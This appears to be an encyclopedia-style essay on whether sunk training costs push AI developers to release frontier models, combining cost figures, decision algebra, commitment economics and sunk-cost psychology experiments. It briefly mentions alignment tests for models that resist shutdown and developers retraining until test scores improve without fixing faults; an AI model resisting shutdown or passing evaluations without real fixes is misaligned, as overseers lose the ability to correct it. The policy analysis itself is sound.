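# Sunk costs and the decision to release an already-trained AI model

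## The decision to release a trained model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability when it is built. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend months training one, and they cannot fully know what it will do until it exists. They then make a go/no-go decision about whether to release it to the public. At that point they have already paid for the training, and neither choice can undo that spending. Researchers who study organisations have long asked whether spending of this kind makes it harder to stop a project. The same question now applies to AI developers, whose largest projects cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more before anyone can test the finished model.

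### From training run to release

A training run produces a file containing the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. These numbers start out close to random. In the first phase, pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch the training software slightly adjusts every number in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In the second phase, post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and has it attempt tasks, rewarding the attempts that succeed. Copying the finished file costs next to nothing.

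Developers don't program a model's abilities by hand, so they have to test the trained model to find out what it can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) divides tests for severe harm into two kinds. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether the model could, for example, break into computer systems or help somebody obtain a weapon. Alignment tests measure whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully without anyone asking it to, for instance by resisting shutdown. Developers run many of these tests themselves and may also let outside researchers and auditors test the model.

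Internal deployment is the developer's own use of an unreleased model, for example to write code or run experiments. A restricted release gives the model only to selected users, or to everyone with some capabilities blocked. A general release opens it to the public, through an app or through an interface on which other firms build products. Some developers publish the model's weights, which they cannot recall afterward because anyone may have kept a copy.

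These steps can overlap, and staff may be using a model while testers are still working on it. Shevlane and colleagues describe safe deployment as gradual, with the developer widening access as evidence of safety accumulates. Testing also continues after release, partly because users find applications and prompts that no tester thought of, and partly because the developer may keep changing the model. "The release decision" is therefore usually several smaller decisions, of which general release is the most visible.

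### The forms a refusal can take

A developer with doubts about a finished model has several alternatives to a full release. It can cancel the model and shelve the weights for good. It can delay the release while testers finish or engineers build safeguards. It can retrain the model, either by repeating only the post-training or, at far greater cost, by starting from scratch. It can also restrict the release or keep the model for its own staff to use.

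The alternatives to release differ greatly in how much the developer gives up. Cancellation forfeits everything except the lessons learned, while a short delay costs some weeks of sales. Using the model only internally may preserve much of its value, particularly if it speeds up the developer's own research.

Restricting a model's release or retraining it does not necessarily make it safe. Shevlane and colleagues warn that even a restricted, scaled-back deployment could pose an extreme risk if the model is sufficiently capable and poorly aligned. They also warn that a developer can retrain a model until its scores on the available tests improve without fixing the underlying fault.

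If a company does not release a model it has trained, that is only weak evidence that safety worries were the reason. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, list models that companies train and never release among the ordinary costs of research. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company held a model back because its performance was disappointing or because it seemed dangerous.

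### Whether to train, whether to deploy

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish responsible training, which concerns whether and how to train a new model that shows early signs of risk, from responsible deployment, which concerns whether, when and how to deploy a model that may be risky. Each has its own evidence and remedies.

Before a large training run, the developer can study weaker models, either its earlier releases or small experimental versions, to try to forecast what the planned model will be able to do. During the run, it can repeat tests for dangerous capabilities and alignment at regular intervals. If the results are worrying enough, it should delay a scheduled run or pause one in progress. It can then investigate the cause, change the data or training methods, or settle for a smaller model. Under a mature system of regulation, an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve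 a risky run before it went ahead.

At the deployment stage, testers can examine the trained model itself. They can recommend against deployment or suggest changes to the plan, such as a narrower group of users or stronger guardrails. One proposal is that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for this testing, including the time outsiders get with the model.

Evidence about a model improves as its developer spends more on it. A decision not to train rests on forecasts from weaker systems, which supporters of training can always dispute, while a decision not to deploy can rest on the finished model's observed behavior. On the evidence alone, the decision not to deploy should be easier to defend. If it is harder in practice, something other than evidence must be the reason.

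In a footnote, Shevlane and colleagues advise developers not to plan their research as though every training run will finish on schedule, and to have other useful work ready for the idle chips if a run stops. They also advise against firm promises to customers or investors to release a particular model on a particular date. Failing that, developers should at least keep the freedom to switch to a smaller or less risky version. This advice makes sense only if arrangements made before training can limit a developer's choices afterwards.

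### What the developer has paid

Public discussion of "the cost of a model" often conflates the cost of the final training run, the developer's total research spending, and its long-term contracts for computing power.

The final training run produces the named model. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) collects early figures for the cost of training. Lambda, a cloud provider, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, cost over $4.6 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost "more than" $100 million. In August 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected models costing over $1 billion to appear in 2024, and perhaps a $10 billion model by 2025.

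Epoch AI estimates training costs more systematically, by adding the cost of energy to the value that the chips, servers and networking equipment lose during a run. Across 45 models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out, it found that costs grew 2.4 times a year. The commentator Dror Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's database to plot the record cost of a training run over time, up to July 2026. The record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices. That is about a doubling each year, a little slower than the earlier trend.

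These are the best figures for a single run in 2026, but they are uncertain because the database covers only some models and a new estimate can change the record. By this accounting, Amodei's billion-dollar model has yet to arrive, though he may have been using a broader definition of cost. Altman's $100 million can't simply be multiplied by ten, because a tenfold rise to hundreds of millions implies that GPT-4 cost tens of millions by Epoch AI's method. Altman must therefore have been counting more than hardware wear and electricity.

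A company's total research spending is much larger than the cost of its final training runs. Before a final run begins, the company pays for experiments at various scales, for generating artificial training data and for testing ideas that mostly fail. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs for released models. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. The sample is small and Denain and Wu stress that the error bars are wide, but final runs accounted for a minority of research computing spending at all three companies.

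Totals for 2026 are far higher, but they mix research with the cost of serving customers, so none of them is the cost of a single model. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

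The third sum is money the developer has committed to spend. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, came to $900.9 billion in its latest filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic has not yet paid most of that money, and the chips it pays for can train or run another model if the developer shelves this one.

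By the time a developer decides whether to release a model, it has paid for both the final training run and the research behind it. Most of the research money had already been spent when the developer chose to start the final run. If OpenAI's proportions for 2024 are typical, final runs add only about a tenth to a year's spending on research computing, though these estimates leave out salaries, which would shift the proportion somewhat. That tenth is still a very large sum, and it is tied to one product with a name, a launch plan and a team, while the research money is spread across many experiments.

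### Sunk cost and escalation

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Because it is the same whatever a person does next, it gives no reason by itself to prefer one option over another. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to favour an option because something has already been spent on it. Suppose two developers have identical models, with the same prospects and the same worrying test results, but one paid $50 million for its model and the other paid $500 million. If only the second releases its model, and the developers differ only in what they paid, that is the sunk-cost effect.

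Escalation of commitment is a broader idea than the sunk-cost effect. It means persisting with a chosen course, or investing more in it, after evidence that the course is failing. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw opened the research on it in 1976 with an experiment on investment decisions. The term covers this behaviour whatever its cause. Possible causes include the sunk-cost effect, unwillingness to admit a mistake, and fear of what outsiders will think.

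Findings about managers who keep investing in losing ventures may apply only in part to the release of a trained AI model. In a typical case of escalation, the bad news concerns the investment itself, such as a product that does not sell or a bridge that runs over budget. A trained model can fail its safety tests and still be likely to succeed commercially. Releasing it would mean persisting despite bad news, but much of the possible harm would fall on people outside the company.

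It can also be unclear what counts as bad news about a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose models, and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Where no agreed standard settles how much risk is too much, developers have to rely more on their own judgement, and the people exercising it often work for the organisation that paid for the training.

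Deciding not to release a trained model may be harder than deciding not to train it, and some of the possible reasons involve no error. A finished model has value to its owner that a plan lacks, and a sensible company would weigh that value even if it had forgotten what it spent on training. Other reasons are psychological, since the people who approved the training must now judge the result. There may also be outside pressure from investors who expect a product or rivals about to launch theirs. Several of these reasons may apply at once, and they call for different remedies. For example, a company that struggles to be objective about its own project can let someone else decide, but that would not remove the pressure of a release date it has promised to shareholders.

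Nobody has measured escalation inside an AI developer. The evidence consists of company publications and filings, press reports and testimony. These can establish what a company spent, and sometimes whether it released, delayed or withheld a model. They seldom show why, and they cannot show what the same people would have decided about the same model had it cost a tenth as much. Experimenters can make that comparison because they set the amount already spent, but their participants have mostly been students or managers with far less at stake than a company deciding whether to release a frontier model.

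## Why refusal costs more after training even without bias

A developer without sunk-cost bias would still release some models that it would have declined to train. The cost of a training run counts against going ahead with it, but once the developer has paid, that cost no longer counts against release. Simple algebra can be used to calculate the size of this effect and compare it with a bias toward releasing models because they were expensive to build.

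### What changes when the developer has paid

Let V be the gain the developer expects from releasing the model, compared with not releasing it. C is the cost of training, q is the chance that release leads to serious harm, and L is the loss the developer itself would bear from that harm. The expected loss is q times L, so a 10% chance of losing $20 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $2 billion.

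Before training, the developer should go ahead if

V − C − qL > 0.

After training, it should release the model if

V − qL > 0.

C no longer appears because it is now a sunk cost. Solving each condition for q gives the highest chance of harm the developer should accept, which is (V − C)/L before training and V/L afterwards.

In an invented example, release would bring in $1.5 billion, training costs $0.5 billion, and the developer would lose $20 billion if serious harm followed. The highest acceptable chance of harm is then 5% before training and 7.5% after it.

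Suppose the true chance is 6%. A developer that knew this before training should not train the model, because it would expect to lose $0.2 billion. If it finds out only after training, it would expect to be $0.3 billion better off releasing the model than shelving it. It should then regret the training run but still release the model, and it can do both consistently.

A developer with a sunk-cost bias might also count half of C, or $0.25 billion, as a reason to release, because shelving the model would feel like a waste. Its limit would then rise from 7.5% to 8.75%. Of the 3.75 percentage points between 5% and 8.75%, 2.5 come from no longer counting C as a cost and 1.25 come from bias. An outsider who knew only that the developer was stricter about plans than about finished models could not tell how much of the difference was due to bias.

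The size of the arithmetic part depends on the ratio of C to V. Training costs a third of V in the example, so the limit is a third lower before training than after it. For the biggest developers the fraction is probably much smaller. Epoch AI puts the cost of a single final training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, and EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October 2026. If a new model added $8 billion to a developer's income, a $0.5 billion run would make the limit before training only a sixteenth lower. A smaller developer that has staked most of its money on one run is closer to the example.

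Bias doesn't shrink in the same way, because it depends on what people inside the company think the model cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research computing in 2024 as on the final training runs for released models. If the developer in the example thought of its model as a $5 billion project and counted half of that as a reason to release, it would accept a 20% chance of harm, while the arithmetic limit would stay at 7.5%.

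V can also change during training. Developers drop some disappointing models before they reach a release decision, so the models that do reach one tend to be the successes. If early tests suggest that the model will earn $3 billion instead of $1.5 billion, the limit doubles to 15%. Good news about a model's abilities therefore makes refusal harder, and the same abilities may worry the safety testers.

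A fallback reduces the cost of refusing a full release. Suppose a restricted release would bring in a third of the money, $0.5 billion, with a tenth of the risk. A full release is then better than a restricted one only if q is below about 5.6%, which removes most of the gap that training created. This holds only if the restriction does cut the risk, and Shevlane and colleagues warned that it may not.

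### The developer's loss and society's

L covers only the developer's own losses from lawsuits, departing customers, new regulation or a fall in its market value. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If L included their losses and came to $200 billion instead of $20 billion, the highest acceptable chance of harm after training would be 0.75%.

Ignoring other people's losses affects the limit much more than the training cost does. In the example, it raises the limit by 6.75 points, while paying for training raises it by 2.5 and the bias by 1.25. A developer with no sunk-cost bias would still accept ten times as much risk as society should.

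That comparison is a little unfair to the developer, because it counts all of society's losses but only the developer's gains. Users often get more out of a product than they pay for it. If release were worth $15 billion to everyone combined, society's limit would be back at 7.5%. The developer is too willing to release only if outsiders' share of the harm is larger than their share of the benefit. That seems likely for the kinds of harm Shevlane and colleagues discuss, such as attacks on computer systems, but it has to be judged for particular models and doesn't follow from the formula.

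Competition can make even a developer's own loss from a catastrophe irrelevant to its decision to release. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The winner takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both rivals suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't, whichever of them deployed it. Each therefore faces the same expected loss whether it leads or follows, so the loss doesn't affect its choice between the two.

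Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system is safe, each rival would lose $20 billion in a catastrophe, and deploying costs $0.5 billion. Leading then beats following whenever the prize exceeds about $0.56 billion, but deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds about $2.8 billion. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it by raising the upper threshold but not the lower one.

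In Tan's model, the leader pays the $0.5 billion when it deploys. A developer with a finished model has already paid most of that. If it has paid all of it, it does better by deploying first however small the prize, because the cost of building the system was the only deterrent in this kind of race.

But this argument makes the strong assumptions that a developer gains nothing by waiting and that its rival is about to deploy something equally dangerous. If waiting might encourage the rival to wait too, the catastrophe no longer cancels out when the developer compares releasing with waiting. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who modelled the choice before a race begins, found that both sides can hold back if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

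One of Tan's proposed remedies would make the developer liable for the damage to both rivals. In the earlier example, full liability would raise L to $200 billion and lower the developer's limit to society's 0.75%. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could collect after an existential disaster. Tan replies that a developer can't tell in advance whether a failure would be that large, so the threat of liability would still deter it.

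### When training is worthwhile only if refusal is possible

So far q has been known. Now suppose that before training, q is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, and only tests on the trained model will show which. The other figures stay the same.

If q is 2%, release is worth $1.5 billion minus an expected loss of $0.4 billion, or $1.1 billion. If q is 20%, the expected loss is $4 billion and release is worth −$2.5 billion. A developer that will shelve the model if q is 20% gets $1.1 billion half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of $0.55 billion. Training costs $0.5 billion, so it is barely worthwhile, with an expected gain of $0.05 billion. If the developer will release the model regardless, the average falls to −$0.7 billion, and training is worth −$1.2 billion.

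The ability to refuse is thus worth $1.25 billion here, and training would not be worthwhile without it. Training breaks even only if there is less than a 4% chance that the developer releases the model in the bad case anyway. Planning to test the model and then decide is a good reason to start a training run only if the developer could really decide either way.

An unbiased developer that would bear the full $20 billion has a financial reason to keep its promise to refuse, because shelving the model in the bad case saves it $2.5 billion. Even if it counted half of the training cost as a reason to release, it would still refuse. It would have to count five times the training cost to change its decision.

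The promise to shelve a bad model fails much more easily if the developer expects to bear less of the loss. Suppose it would lose only $5 billion if the model caused harm. Releasing the model at a 20% chance of harm is then worth $0.5 billion to the developer, so it will release the model even without bias. A regulator that counts the full $20 billion should approve the training run only if it is at least 96% sure that the developer would shelve a bad model, and it can work out that the developer wouldn't want to.

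The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott studied promises of this type. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains their idea with the example of a river that floods. A government may announce that it will never bail out people who lose their homes to a flood. But after a flood, helping them is the better choice, and everyone knows this from what governments have done before. So nobody believes the announcement, and people have less reason to avoid building by the river.

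A similar problem can arise inside a company. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) describe lenders who cannot tell good projects from bad ones at the outset. When a project proves to be poor, the lenders may keep funding it because the earlier money is gone and finishing now looks better than stopping. Entrepreneurs with bad projects know this and apply. In an AI company, the people proposing a training run may know more about its risks than the executives who approve it. If they know that the chance of harm is about 6%, they know that the executives would turn down the plan but release the finished model, so they only need to get the run started.

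Dewatripont and Maskin suggest spreading credit among many lenders, which makes it harder to refinance a bad project and so discourages people from starting one. They add that this puts too much weight on short-term returns. Spreading credit would help little with a trained model, because releasing it takes little new money, so lenders have little to withhold. Dewatripont and Roland (2000), surveying later work on the bailing out of loss-making firms, treat such bailouts as a problem of commitment once costs are sunk.

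Arkes and Blumer, two psychologists, quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents could challenge the licences. The executive predicted that with a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground, "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer call that reasoning irrational. But a half-built plant costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, so the executive could have been right even if the regulators were unbiased and compared only future costs and benefits.

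In the running example, a regulator that weighed all the costs and benefits to society would set its limit at 0.5% before training and 0.75% after. A developer can get the higher limit by training the model before anyone asks. In monetary policy, the economists who followed Kydland and Prescott looked more to institutions than to binding rules. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the two economists, several countries handed decisions to independent central bankers with targets fixed in advance.

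### The case for honouring sunk costs

The formulas treat past spending as irrelevant. Several economists and philosophers think this is often too simple. If they are right, some of what looks like bias in a developer may be good sense.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a long review by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, accepts the textbook case. If one option returns $10 and the other $6, it is a mistake to pick the $6 option because you picked it last time. But real choices also involve switching costs, uncertainty and the chance to learn something by finishing. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that it can be rational to consider past spending because of the information it carries, reputation, or limits on money and time.

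Past spending is most informative when a project is unfinished and nobody knows its total cost, because it helps in estimating how much remains to be spent. That estimate can help with a progress decision, a choice whether to spend more to finish something begun, such as a training run. Releasing a finished model is a utilization decision, a choice whether to use something already paid for. At that stage, tests of the model are a far better guide than the amount spent on training it.

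Uncertainty can justify continuing a poor project. McAfee and colleagues, quoted by Gwern, point out that a nuclear reactor is extremely expensive to restart after a shutdown, so when energy prices swing widely, an owner might sensibly keep an unprofitable one running in case prices rise. The same reasoning favours holding back a trained model, because the developer cannot take back published weights. Storing the weights costs almost nothing, and the developer can release the model later if the tests improve, although it will lose value as rivals catch up.

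A developer that has spent nearly all its money on one model has a better excuse for releasing it, because it can't easily train another and may go out of business if it shelves this one. That is a real cost of refusal and belongs in V, but it doesn't reduce the harm that release would do to others.

Reputation is a reason to persist if partners will invest more in a joint project when they trust each other to see it through. A developer's business customers may well want a supplier that delivers what it announces. The public has more use for a developer known for stopping when it should. (Managers may also delay abandoning a project to protect their own standing, as Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev (2013), in *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, show in a model.)

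Baliga and Ely (2011) assume in *Mnemonomics* that people have limited memory. Someone who has forgotten why they began a project can treat the money they put into it as a sign that they once had good reasons. A company with written records has less need to infer its reasons from its spending. The people deciding on release also have test results that nobody had when training began.

Gwern's review is much less critical of individuals than of organisations. It concludes that sunk costs are probably a problem in large organisations, perhaps an unavoidable one, and that people honour them more readily when somebody else is paying. A frontier AI developer is a large organisation spending mostly other people's money, so the review gives little reason to think it avoids the problem.

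The most recent defence of honouring sunk costs appeals to stability. In *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), Johannes Müller-Trede, a decision-making researcher at IESE Business School, argues that leaders who reverse course at every setback may never reach a later success. He accepts that the Anglo-French Concorde airliner called for a change of direction, but points to Apple's Lisa computer of 1983, an expensive failure whose graphical interface went into the Macintosh a year later. Examples like this are easy to pick once you know how things turned out, as is the article's example of the novelist John le Carré, whose third book was a bestseller after two modest sellers. And a developer that shelves a model still keeps what it learned from building it.

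*Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) argues that because people often have no settled preference between two options, choosing afresh each time can lead them in circles, so it is reasonable to stick with what they already have or have already chosen. In simulations in the paper's supplement, two imaginary traders with the same incomplete preferences received identical offers for 50 rounds. When they had no preference between trading and keeping what they had, one chose at random and the other declined to trade. Over a million runs, the trader who declined often finished with a clearly better bundle of goods than the other, and finished with a clearly worse one only 0.24% of the time.

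A company might be in this position if it could not weigh, say, a new medical tool against a small chance of a disaster. The defence then covers sticking to the original plan, but it stops applying once the company has a clear preference, as it would with q at 20%. The defence also applies equally to every earlier choice. If the company announced before training that it would shelve any model that failed a certain test, stability is a reason to shelve a model that fails. The traders in the simulations owned all the goods they were trading, so their mistakes harmed nobody else.

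Some philosophers go further and argue that the past can matter for its own sake. Thomas Kelly holds that a later success can redeem an earlier sacrifice. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of his examples, in which people have sacrificed a great deal for a worthwhile goal and others don't want those sacrifices to have been in vain. In *Sunk Costs* (2004), Brian Weatherson finds the idea interesting but asks which past actions deserve redeeming. The Boston Red Sox didn't redeem a bad $5 million signing by continuing to play someone who could no longer hit. The years researchers gave to a model may be more worth redeeming than a baseball contract. But the people the model might harm didn't make that sacrifice and have no duty to help redeem it.

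Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, defends honouring sunk costs by appealing to how people want to be seen. If you buy an opera ticket and stay at home, you show that you misjudged something, and it is reasonable to want a life story with fewer such mistakes. That reason to go disappears if a clerk gave you the ticket by accident instead of a $100 bill, although you have lost just as much money. Doody accepts that other considerations can outweigh the wish to look consistent, and that honouring sunk costs remains irrational for anyone whose main aim is to make money. A company is usually in that position with its investors. Its executives may want to protect their own life stories, but that is a poor reason to expose strangers to a 20% chance of serious harm.

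These are all reasons for the person who paid. In the example, outsiders would bear $180 billion of the $200 billion loss, and the developer's budget, memory and pride give them no reason to accept that risk. Some outsiders, such as customers who depend on the product, do benefit when the developer finishes what it starts, and society's gain should include their benefit.

### Would someone who got the model for free release it?

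An epigraph in Gwern's review suggests avoiding the sunk cost fallacy by occasionally pretending that you have just been teleported into your current situation. In Doody's more exact version, you honour a sunk cost if you choose one thing but would have chosen the other had you not paid, with everything else the same. For example, someone honours a sunk cost if they go to the opera in a snowstorm because they paid $100 for a ticket, but would have stayed at home if they had found the ticket in the street.

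For an AI developer, the question is whether someone who had been handed the finished model for free would release it. With the figures used above, the answers at different chances of harm are:

| Chance of harm | Worth training? | Would someone who got it free release it? | Would a developer that counts half of C release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8% | No | No | Yes |
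| 10% | No | No | No |

Bias changes the decision only at 8% risk. At 6%, the new owner would release the model too, although the developer's release may look like escalation to anyone who knows that the developer would have rejected the plan at that risk.

Biologists have run a version of this test on mice. In an experiment by Maestripieri and Alleva that Gwern describes, some mothers raised four pups from birth, while others raised eight until researchers removed four a few hours before a male intruder arrived. The two groups defended their litters about equally, although the second had put far more into raising theirs. Mothers that still had eight pups fought harder. The mothers responded to what they stood to lose, as would someone who had been given a trained model for free.

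With people and companies, it is hard to keep everything else the same. The new owner needs the developer's bank balance, or any difference in their decisions may just reflect the fact that one of them is short of money. The developer's promises are harder to deal with. If it told investors before training that the model would be out by a certain date, a new owner who inherits that promise might release the model, while one who doesn't might wait. The question is therefore worth asking both with and without the promise. If the answer changes only when the promise is removed, the developer is leaning toward release because of the promise, and urging it to forget the money already spent won't help.

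A team that has spent a year on a model may also sincerely overestimate its safety or value. If q is really 8% and the team estimates 7%, the formula favors release, and the sunk cost has affected the decision without appearing in the calculation. The test is much more useful if people who had no part in the training estimate V and q.

Someone who got the model for free might still release it at a 7% chance of harm, because they, like the developer, would bear only $20 billion of the $200 billion loss. If they had to bear the whole loss and stood to gain only $1.5 billion, they would refuse to release it if the chance of harm were above 0.75%.

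## Does money already spent change the choice?

Psychologists test whether past spending affects decisions by giving two groups of people the same choice, varying only what each group has already paid, and comparing the answers. Nobody can run this experiment with a finished frontier model, so psychologists use cheaper things. Arkes and Blumer published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1985. Researchers have since tested the effect with real money, larger samples and company merger records, and have often found it smaller than the early results suggested.

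### A radar-evading plane and a theatre season

In the most quoted question, college students imagined running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a radar-evading plane that was faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would spend the last 10% of the money to finish their own plane. Another 60 students read that the better plane was already on sale when an employee proposed using the company's last $1 million of research money to start developing a radar-evading plane. Only 10 of them (17%) would go ahead.

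The two groups' choices differed in more than the money already spent. A $1 million plane might be worse than a $10 million one, so Arkes and Blumer repeated the question about starting from scratch with a budget of $10 million. Again 10 of 60 students said yes. But finishing the old plane cost only $1 million, and someone who ignored sunk costs entirely could reasonably agree to spend $1 million but not $10 million. The students who had already invested were also close to finishing, while the others had not begun, so it is unclear whether the earlier spending or being nearly done influenced their answers.

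Arkes and Blumer also asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among those who had already invested and 34% among those who hadn't. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the optimism led people to keep spending or resulted from the decision to do so. If a team's estimate of its model's safety rose in this way, its reasoning would not sound like a sunk-cost argument.

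The theatre experiment used real money. Arkes and Blumer randomly charged the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre either the normal price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. They dropped six people who were buying as couples and counted ticket stubs for the rest. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for the $13 group and 3.29 for the $8 group. Over the last five plays, six to nine months after the purchase, the groups did not differ significantly.

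This experiment was small, with 17 to 19 people in each group. The differences in the first half of the season count as statistically significant only because Arkes and Blumer tested only for a difference in the direction they expected. A $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount did, which is odd if the amount paid is what matters.

A question about ski trips is even weaker evidence. Students imagined they had bought a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. But when Arkes and Blumer told other students they had won a free trip to either place, with the same prices and the same expected enjoyment, 44 of 86 still chose Michigan. These students had paid nothing, and some may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip. When another 181 students answered the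 original question, only about a third chose Michigan. Studying economics made no difference, even for a class that had covered sunk costs earlier that semester.

In the simplest question, a student had two identical TV dinners, bought for $3 and $5, and could eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 dinner. Past spending swayed about a quarter of the students when nothing else was at stake.

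### Spending more and using what you have

Garland and Conlon, in *Too Close to Quit* (1998), and later Moon (2001) urged researchers to distinguish progress decisions from utilization decisions. In a progress decision, such as the one about the plane, the benefits arrive only if the decision-maker spends more, and stopping forfeits what has already been spent. In a utilization decision, such as whether to use the theatre tickets, the owner can enjoy the benefits immediately without spending more.

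Arkes and Blumer explain both with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. In that theory, each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of the dollars lost, a football game would give you 2 units of enjoyment, and driving there through a snowstorm is as bad as losing $4, which is 2 units of pain. With a free ticket, you wouldn't care whether you went. If you had paid $12 for the ticket, staying home would leave you with about 3.5 units of pain. Going would combine the ticket and the storm into a $16 loss, which is 4 units of pain, or 2 after subtracting your enjoyment of the game. You would therefore go, because the storm adds less pain when you already have a loss.

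In a progress decision, the same curve makes someone who has already lost a lot willing to risk a little more for a chance to break even. People also particularly dislike losses that are certain, and cancelling a project makes its loss certain.

Continuing a training run is a progress decision. Releasing a finished model is mostly a utilization decision, though serving customers and building safeguards cost money. Retraining a faulty model instead is another progress decision, and the money already spent may then make the developer less likely to choose the safer option.

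Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions suggests why. Students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new printing press. A bankrupt competitor then offered them a press for $10,000 that was 50% faster than theirs and cost about half as much to run. When the company had bought trucks, 49 of 64 students accepted the offer, compared with 43 of 81 when it had bought a press. Some of those who refused explained that they already had a good, expensive new press. A developer that has just paid for one training run may be reluctant to pay for another for much the same reason.

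### The pull of an almost finished project

Garland (1990) asked people whether they would put more money into an ongoing project and varied the share of the budget already spent. Their willingness rose linearly with that share. But a project that has used 90% of its budget is usually about 90% finished, so the result may reflect a completion effect, in which people want more to finish a project as it nears its end, regardless of how much was spent.

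In later experiments, Garland and Newport (1991) varied the absolute sum spent separately from the share of the budget spent, and found that persistence depended on the share. Conlon and Garland (1993) compared the effects of information about how much had been spent on a research project and how close it was to completion. Closeness to completion seemed to drive further investment. Garland and Conlon extended this work to experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students in *Too Close to Quit*. They again found that completion mattered a great deal, and saw no sign of a typical sunk-cost effect.

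However, in a role-playing experiment that varied sunk cost and completion separately, business students became more willing to continue an IT project as the amount already spent rose. The dispute is therefore unresolved, but the results from bank managers make it harder to dismiss the completion effect as something found only in undergraduates.

If being close to completion affects the decision more than the amount already spent, a developer would find it about as hard to stop a $5 million run at 90% as a $500 million one, and the rise in training costs over the past few years would not by itself have made stopping any harder. Wanting to finish is also often sensible, because near the end the owner has to spend only a little more to get the benefits.

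How completion affects a release decision depends on what the staff regard as the project. If the project is the model, it is complete when training ends. If the project is the launch, training and testing are only stages of it, and staff deciding on release are in roughly the same position as the students considering the half-obsolete plane, with 90% of the work done. Nobody has tested which view AI developers take, but a company that has already given the model a name and a launch plan probably sees the launch as the end of the project.

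### Averages across many experiments

A meta-analysis by Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015) combined 98 results from experiments on monetary sunk costs from 1976 to 2013. The sunk-cost effect averaged about 0.5 standard deviations between groups (Cohen's d), which is conventionally considered medium. It was 0.58 for utilization decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Releasing a finished model is a utilization decision and continuing training is a progress decision, so on these figures, release is at least as exposed to the effect.

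The effect did change differently over time in the two kinds of decision. In utilization decisions, it was strongest just after payment and faded with delay, as it had among the theatregoers. Researchers call this payment depreciation, because people gradually write off what they paid. Gourville and Soman (1998) found that members of a health club came most often right after paying. In progress decisions, the effect was larger after a long delay. Roth and colleagues suggest that elapsed time acts as a further investment, and people usually keep spending money on the project too.

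A delay between training and release might therefore reduce the influence of the training cost, which would be a small extra benefit of longer testing. But the evidence comes mostly from everyday purchases, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that four weeks might be a long time for a €20 theatre ticket and a short time for a €1 million business investment. Companies also have accountants who keep track of past spending.

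People familiar with economics were not reliably less susceptible to the sunk cost effect in either kind of decision. In progress decisions, non-students seemed less susceptible than students, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only three samples consisted of non-students who knew much about economic decisions. The 0.44 average for progress decisions includes experiments that did not separate sunk cost from completion, so part of it may be due to the completion effect.

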